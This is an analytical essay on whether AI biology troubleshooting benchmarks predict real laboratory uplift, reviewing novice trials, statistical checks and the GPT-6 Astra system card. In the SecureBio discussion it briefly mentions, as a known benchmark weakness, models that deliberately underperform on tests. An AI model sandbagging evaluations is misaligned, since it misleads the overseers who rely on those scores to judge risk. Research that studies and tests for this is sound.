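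The evidence for a single profile in *BenchBench-Protocol* is weaker than its conclusion suggests. All 149 tasks have the same format and grader, which could make the models look more alike, and some task types have only a handful of tasks. *BenchBench-Protocol* also mentions one exception, which is that Claude Opus 5 and the GPT models did well on staining and imaging tasks compared with the open models.

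In LABBench2, each type of sequence task has 20 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of 11 points. Two models' scores on one type must differ by about 31 points to reach the conventional threshold for statistical significance. Patterns that hold across all models are therefore much better established than one model's apparent strengths.

### How many models, and which ones

Correlations from a few models are very imprecise. With ten unrelated models, an observed correlation of 0.80 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.34 to 0.95. With 53 models, the interval is 0.68 to 0.88, still too wide to say with much confidence that Epoch AI's correlations of 0.79 and 0.68 differ.

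Hardy and colleagues point out that many leaderboard entries are adjusted, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. Ten versions of Llama might share an inherited weakness in primer design, so treating them as independent would count the same pattern ten times. Desai and colleagues accounted for this by grouping their 53 models into 31 families and resampling whole families to calculate confidence intervals. If each family counted as one model, the interval around 0.80 would be 0.62 to 0.90.

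Biology researchers could copy a further check from *AGC-Bench* (2026), a collection of creativity tests. Its developers repeated their factor analysis on 500 random subsets of 60 from their 83 models, and again with one area of creativity left out. They also analysed the tests separately by type of scoring. A factor that appears with only one type is probably a method effect. Resampling can't correct for the fact that even models from different companies learn from much of the same internet text.

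Saturation distorts correlations too. If the ten best models score between 96% and 99% on a test, their order is mostly luck, and the test will correlate poorly with other tests. A researcher might mistake that for evidence that the test measures a separate skill. Desai and colleagues excluded four benchmarks because the best model was barely ahead of the median one. They excluded four more because the model rankings on those benchmarks agreed poorly with an earlier study's, probably due to answer formatting.

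### Whether people and models have the same skills

All these methods describe differences between models, and people may differ in other ways. People specialise, so a molecular biologist can be excellent at PCR and unable to program. A language model learns both from the same training run, so the two skills may improve together in models but not in people. On ABC-Bench, for example, coding was the experts' weak point, but SecureBio found that they came closest to the models on the task that needed the most biological creativity.

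Difficulty can also differ between people and models. The 40 hacking challenges in Meta's report are labeled for difficulty by how quickly people solved them, and three of the four models succeeded more often on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. Meta suggests that human labels don't always fit models. The evidence is thin, because there were only eight hard challenges and each of those three models solved one.

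A more precise approach is to look for individual questions that are unusually hard for one group among test-takers of equal overall skill. Psychologists call this differential item functioning. Suppose a question describes a failed PCR in which the written protocol is correct but a student forgot to mix the tube. The researcher sorts experts and models into bands by their scores on the other questions, then compares how many in each band got this one right. These numbers are also invented:

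| Score on the other questions | Experts who got it right | Models that got it right |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 6 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Middle | 12 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| High | 16 of 20 | 11 of 20 |

For each band, the researcher multiplies the number of experts who were right by the number of models that were wrong, and the number of experts who were wrong by the number of models that were right. The first products add up to 420 and the second to 120. Dividing one by the other gives 3.5, so an expert's odds of a right answer are 3.5 times those of a model with the same overall score. (This is the Mantel-Haenszel method. When the bands differ in size, each product must first be divided by the number of test-takers in its band.)

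A question with such a result may still be a good one. Experts may do better because they have made that mistake themselves, and a troubleshooting test should reward that kind of knowledge. Or the question may rely on a laboratory abbreviation that models misread. Specialists have to read the question to decide. They should expect some false alarms, because on a test with 322 questions, about 16 would be flagged by chance at the usual 5% threshold.

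Existing expert baselines, such as VCT's 36 virologists, are too small for this, but a researcher can still compare how experts and a model score on groups of similar questions. Suppose experts score 50% both on questions about mistakes in carrying out a protocol and on questions about wrong values in the text, while a model scores 35% and 65%. Both average 50%, but the model does worse than the experts on the first group and better on the second. With 50 questions in each group, the gap between the model's two scores is 1.24 in log-odds, about three standard errors from zero, before allowing for noise in the experts' scores.

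Comparisons within one test can't detect a disadvantage that affects every question equally. If a format makes every question harder for models, their overall scores fall too, so the method matches them with weaker experts and no question stands out. To detect such a disadvantage, the researcher has to match people and models on their scores from another test with a different format.

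## Comparing scores with laboratory performance and deciding what they support

The checks so far compare one set of written answers with another. They can show that a score measures skill at answering troubleshooting questions, but people who rely on these scores usually want to know whether a model helps someone get an experiment to work. To find that out, researchers have to ask people to do the experiment with and without a model, and compare how many succeed.

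### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind at the time. One of the senior authors was Righetti, whose 2024 post had questioned OpenAI's evidence about o1-preview. In the summer of 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

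The five tasks were measuring small volumes with a pipette, keeping human cells alive in culture, assembling pieces of DNA into larger rings, producing a harmless virus, and measuring an amount of RNA. Together they modelled the stages of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, but they were separate exercises with safe materials. Participants received goals without protocols and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked, and the staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used a model.

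The trial used models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with their safety filters switched off. The researchers chose them for their scores on benchmarks including ProtocolQA and VCT. One of the models, o3, had outscored nearly every virologist on VCT. If high scores on these benchmarks guaranteed useful help in the laboratory, the trial should have detected that help.

The main outcome was success at all three central tasks: cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with models either reducing the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

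The interval is wide because almost everyone failed. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and the specialists and forecasters they surveyed expected 12% and 27%. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A trial would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

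### Results on individual tasks and steps

The separate tasks had more successes:

| Task | Internet only | With models | Difference in points (95% interval) | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 59 of 76 | 63 of 77 | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 42 of 76 | 53 of 77 | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| DNA assembly | 14 of 76 | 12 of 77 | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
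| Virus production | 9 of 76 | 14 of 77 | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 5 of 76 | 8 of 77 | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, but every interval is consistent with no effect. Cell culture comes closest to a clear benefit. People with models succeeded at it about six days earlier on average, with an interval of one to eleven days. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of those with models succeeded at cell culture, compared with 62.5% of those without, a statistically significant difference. This comparison is weaker evidence than the full one because people who drop out of one group may differ from those who drop out of the other.

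Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, such as requesting the right materials. The group with models had a higher completion rate than the group without on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has also completed the early ones and is counted each time. An analysis that used only the furthest step each person reached estimated an 81% to 96% probability that models helped, depending on the task.

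After seeing the results, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to AI multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This makes a modest benefit likely and a threefold one unlikely. In *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site, which ran the trial, expresses "some confidence there was not a large effect".

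### Novices answering questions on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a second study from the same month, gave the opposite impression. It also compared novices with and without models, but participants worked entirely on a computer. The tasks came from eight benchmarks, including VCT, LAB-Bench and ABC-Bench, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest ones.

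Access to models raised accuracy about 3.5-fold, from about 5% to just over 17%. The study's headline figure of 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio, so reading it as "four times as accurate" slightly overstates the rise. On VCT, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, while experts scored 22.2%. Novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score. The exception was the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, where they scored 25.3% and the experts 32.5%.

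On many tests, the models scored higher alone than novices did with their help. The best model scored 49.2% on the molecular biology test, nearly twice as much as the novices who could consult models. The novices must often have rejected good advice or failed to ask for it.

Models made no clear difference on one benchmark, a long virology design exercise, where novices scored 58.2% without them and 53.4% with them. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because both groups had received the key research paper. If so, much of the benefit on the other benchmarks came from finding information. But participants also got incomplete instructions for this exercise, so the result is weak evidence either way.

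The study had 57 participants, but only ten of them, all from non-scientific fields, took the written tests. Each of the ten alternated between working with and without models, so differences in ability between participants don't distort the comparison. Ten people are still a small sample of novices, even if they answer many questions. Some participants also had experience testing language models, which most undergraduates lack.

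### Why the two results differ

Low statistical power explains part of the difference. The trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, but probably not one as large as the benefit on computer tasks. If models had multiplied the odds of completing the three central tasks by 4.16, as they did on computer tasks, about 17 of the 77 people with models would have succeeded instead of 4. The two effects differ by 1.68 in log-odds, or about 2.3 standard errors.

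The studies also required different products. In the computer study, a novice could submit the model's answer and get credit if it was right. In the laboratory, the novice still had to turn a right answer into a dish of living cells, and the main outcome required three successes by the same person. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of success at each of three stages from 40% to 50%. The chance of completing all three nearly doubles, from 6.4% to 12.5%, but the trial would usually have missed a change of that size.

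*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, concludes that AI is removing the intellectual obstacles to laboratory work faster than the physical ones. The two studies seem to support this, but some of the laboratory failures were not physical.

In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND published a reanalysis of the DNA assembly task. Before touching a pipette, participants had to work out which pieces of DNA to join, which is a computer problem. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people with models who requested materials had asked for the right pieces, yet only 12 finished the task. That looked like a lack of manual skill. But as Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, point out, many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. The researchers checked the notebooks for each person's last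 attempt:

| Last attempt, among the 60 who requested materials | People |
|---|---|
| Used the wrong pieces | 27 |
| Used the right pieces with the wrong method | 4 |
| Used the right pieces and method, but failed | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

So 31 of the 48 failures involved a mistake that manual skill could not have fixed. Of the 29 people who chose correctly, 12 succeeded, or 41%. People who chose badly might also have failed at the bench, so 41% may be too high for the whole group. But the transcripts show that the models often gave wrong advice, which fits LABBench2, where models had the most trouble finding and changing specific parts of DNA sequences.

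Hands-on work still matters, but it involves several skills that take different amounts of time to learn. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak estimate from SecureBio scientists' own experience that a beginner can learn to pipette in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs weeks to months to learn to recognise common failures and years to learn to diagnose undocumented ones. The trial partly supports these estimates, because more than half of the novices without AI learned to keep cells alive within eight weeks, a much higher share than the researchers had expected. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Troubleshooting benchmarks test diagnosis, so a high score does not establish that a model can teach someone to handle cells.

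How people used the models may also have limited the benefit. About 40% of the group with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph of the cells could have helped with troubleshooting. But neither the amount of text people exchanged with the models nor the number of images they uploaded predicted success at cell culture.

Finally, both studies used models from 2025. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes in the transcripts, and they handle badly written questions better. A new trial could therefore find a larger benefit, so the 2025 trial, though good evidence about the models it used, is poor evidence about GPT-6 Astra.

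### Other laboratory studies

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Employees without laboratory experience had to get harmless bacteria to produce a particular protein. Those with an AI model did somewhat better than those with only the internet, but with about ten participants the difference was not statistically significant.

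The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has reported stronger effects. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, models made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus, and the institute tested feasibility in a laboratory. Writing a feasible protocol is harder than answering a question, but a protocol is still a written product, so this result is more comparable to the computer study than to the trial. The institute also reports that novices with models can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. Hong and colleagues cite the Los Alamos pilot and the institute's report as examples of laboratory work that was either very small or limited to short tasks.

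### Whether benchmark scores predict laboratory results

None of these studies shows whether a model with a higher benchmark score helps people more. Participants in the 2025 trial could use any of the models and switch between them, so the trial gives one result for all the models together. Testing whether benchmark scores correlate with laboratory success requires separate results for several models; two are not enough, because a line can be drawn through any two points.

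SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* suggests starting with specific places in a trial where a model misled people or helped them past a problem, then finding or writing benchmark tasks that test the same thing. If the models that gave bad advice also fail those tasks, researchers could use the tasks to estimate cheaply how much the next model will help. The DNA assembly transcripts are a good source because researchers can check whether the right pieces were chosen.

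For PCR, a researcher could randomly assign novices to one of four models, ask each person to copy the same stretch of DNA, and record where they fail. If one model's users often choose unsuitable primers, a benchmark on primer choice should give that model a low score. If it doesn't, the benchmark misses the problem that mattered in the lab, even if it agrees with every other benchmark.

Newer tests are closer to laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench in November 2026. In its 100 tasks, AI agents interpret raw experimental data instead of the selected images found in papers. This addresses one weakness of earlier tests, but only a comparison with people's results can show whether the scores predict laboratory performance.

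### Using a failed test to rule out a danger

A company may only want to show that a model can't help enough to be dangerous, which doesn't require predicting how much it would help. Righetti argued in 2024 that such a claim requires a test that is clearly easier than the real task and that the model clearly fails. If everyone who can coach a novice through laboratory work can also pass the test, a model that fails the test can't coach a novice.

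OpenAI had cited three tests for o1-preview. Righetti's assessment was roughly this:

| Test | Clearly easier than helping a novice? | Did o1-preview clearly fail? |
|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA, multiple choice | Plausibly | No, it scored 81% and experts 79% |
| Tacit knowledge questions | Uncertain, as OpenAI shared no examples | Unknown, as there was no expert score |
| DNA cloning puzzles | Doubtful, as they were written with professional research in mind | Partly, as it scored 39% and experts 60% |

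No test met both conditions. The cloning puzzles came closest to a clear failure, but a novice might never need to solve anything so difficult. The experts also had specialised DNA software that o1-preview lacked.

A failed test also shows only that the model fails when used the way the researchers used it. Righetti pointed to an earlier set of long biology questions on which novices had improved from 20–30% to 50–70% with GPT-4o. GPT-4o alone later scored about 0% on what seemed to be similar questions, though the questions or the grading may have changed in between. Still, if people can get much more out of a model than a single prompt does, a low score for the model alone is weak evidence that the model can't help them.

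### What conflicting tests do to the argument

Suppose a model passes two troubleshooting tests and fails a third. The results shouldn't be combined by majority vote, because one real failure is enough to rule the model out if the failed test measures something that every laboratory coach needs. For example, a model that can't recognise an impossible temperature in a PCR protocol won't be much help with failed PCRs, however well it answers questions about viruses.

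If a model does well on hard troubleshooting questions and badly on easier ones, the easier test may have a faulty answer key, a grader that rejects sound answers, or a filter that blocks questions. Such a flaw can make the failure much weaker evidence that the model is incapable. In an invented example, a model has a 50% chance of being able to coach novices before it takes a test that capable models fail 5% of the time and incapable ones 70% of the time. Failing the test lowers that chance to 7%. If a faulty answer key raises those failure rates to 40% and 90%, failing lowers it only to 31%.

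Conflicting scores weaken the case that a model is safe until someone explains the conflict. But they don't prove that the model is dangerous, because the tests it passed may be far easier than the real task.

GPT-6 Astra's results have this form, with ProtocolQA as the apparent failure. Astra scored about as well on ProtocolQA as the typical scientist, who could certainly help a beginner with a PCR, so this score doesn't rule out useful help.

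### Benchmarks as one tier of evidence

Epoch AI reached a similar view of company tests in June 2025. It considered low benchmark scores good evidence that a model adds little biological risk, but high scores highly ambiguous. By then, models scored high on nearly all the public benchmarks that companies used, so those benchmarks could no longer provide much evidence that the risk was low.

Epoch AI also argued that the tests did not address the strongest sceptics' view that the real obstacles are manual skill and access to a well-equipped laboratory. Tests that companies don't publish are hard even to interpret. For example, Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 described a planning study in which people with only the internet averaged 25%, and gave a threshold of five times that score. That threshold is 125%, which makes sense only if scores can exceed 100%, and the report did not give the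 range of possible scores.

SecureBio replies to critics of benchmarks by placing them in a hierarchy of evidence:

| Tier | Evidence | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arguments from general principles | They rarely persuade anyone who is sceptical |
| 2 | Benchmarks and other tests on a computer | The link between scores and harm is poorly understood |
| 3 | Trials that compare people with and without AI in a laboratory | They are slow, expensive and easy to design badly |
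| 4 | Real incidents or near misses | They come too late |

On this view, benchmarks are useful because they are cheap and repeatable, even though their results are not conclusive. SecureBio has an interest in defending benchmarks because it makes them, but it also lists their weaknesses at length, including leaked answers and models that deliberately underperform.

The difference in cost between benchmarks and trials is smaller than SecureBio suggests. SecureBio puts a new benchmark at tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars and a good trial at millions. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives $1.9 million for the 2025 trial, an estimated $0.4 million for VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Benchmarks have a clearer advantage in speed, because a company can rerun one on each new model within days. A trial takes months, and four new leading models came out during the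 2025 trial.

A lower tier is sometimes better evidence for a particular decision. A large trial of 2025 models may be less informative about a 2026 model than a good benchmark that includes the mistakes the older models made. METR proposes running trials about twice a year and using them to check the benchmarks that companies rely on in between. This seems the most useful way to combine trials and benchmarks, as long as the trials record enough detail to trace failures to particular pieces of advice.

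### Why companies act before they have proof

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it switched on stricter protections meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or other weapons of mass destruction. It did so because "clearly ruling out" the risk was no longer possible, although it had not shown that Opus 4 could provide such help. Epoch AI largely agreed with the decision but did not consider the tests strong evidence of danger.

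One reason to act early is that wrongly clearing a dangerous model would do far more harm than protecting a harmless one. If it would do 100 times as much harm, protection has the lower expected harm whenever the chance that the model is dangerous is above about 1%. Once a model scores as well as experts, no current benchmark can bring the estimate of that chance down to 1%.

Another reason for early caution is that filters against misuse can take months to develop, as METR points out. A company that waits for a trial to reveal a danger will not have them ready. If it builds them early, it can also find and fix cases where they block legitimate science. A company can tighten the protections later on a model it runs on its own servers, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, so the case for early caution is strongest for downloadable models.

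The objection to this arithmetic is that someone can justify almost any restriction by assuming a large enough harm. And providers' filters already block many legitimate biology tasks. We still need evidence to decide how strict the protections should be and when to relax them.

Opus 4 was one of the models in the 2025 trial, which found no large benefit for novices. That result does not make Anthropic's decision a mistake, because the company had to decide before the trial began, and the trial's interval for a typical task still included a benefit of up to 2.6 times. The trial is a reason to lower estimates of the risk from the models of that time, and METR reports that several people did so.

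### A one-page procedure

Anyone who wants to draw a conclusion from several benchmark scores can fill in one page with five entries:

1. **The claim.** Write down who would do what, with which model and compared with what. "Novices complete a PCR more often with this model than with the internet alone" is specific enough to be wrong.
2. **The tests.** For each test, give the version, number of items, answer format, tools, score and expert baseline, including which statistic the baseline is. For an all-clear, add whether the test is clearly easier than the real task.
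3. **The checks.** Record the results for guessing, noise, shared protocols, answer format, expert groups, answer keys, graders, refusals and leaks. List the checks that nobody has run as well.
4. **The remaining explanations.** List every explanation of the scores that the checks have not excluded, and the cheapest way to test each.
5. **The wording.** Write the strongest sentence that would stay true under all the remaining explanations.

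The kind of evidence sets an upper limit on the wording:

| Evidence | Strongest wording |
|---|---|
| One score without checks | The model scored 60% on this version of the test |
| A score and an expert baseline under the same conditions | The model scored higher than most of these specialists on these questions |
| Agreement between tests in different formats, beyond what general ability explains | The model is good at finding faults in written protocols |
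| A clear failure on a test that is clearly easier than the real task | The model, used in this way, probably can't do the task |
| A laboratory trial | Novices like these succeeded more often with this model, by this amount |

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, is a good example because its tests conflict. The page might look like this:

| Entry | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| Claim | Astra troubleshoots laboratory work better than specialists, and could therefore give a novice the skill that OpenAI thinks novices lack |
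| Tests | VCT: 55.8%, strong expert 31%. TroubleshootingBench: 48.4%, strong expert 36.4%. ProtocolQA without options: 41.4%, strong expert 54%, typical expert about 42% |
| Checks with a result | The choice of items is very unlikely to explain the gap between VCT and ProtocolQA. Neither changing the expert statistic nor changing how refusals count removes it |
| Checks still needed | The same experts on both tests; specialists' review of rejected ProtocolQA answers; both tests in the same format; a laboratory trial with Astra |
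| Remaining explanations | An unusually strong ProtocolQA group; an answer key that rejects sound fixes; a real difference between the skills the tests require |

The claim is too strong because Astra did better than specialists on only two of the three tests, and because these scores don't support inferring a novice's success from written answers. They don't support concluding that Astra is safe either, because it did not clearly fail any of the three tests.

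The strongest claim these results support is that GPT-6 Astra scored above strong specialists on two sets of written troubleshooting questions and about level with a typical scientist on another. The scores do not rule out that it could help a novice in the laboratory, but they do not show how much it would help.
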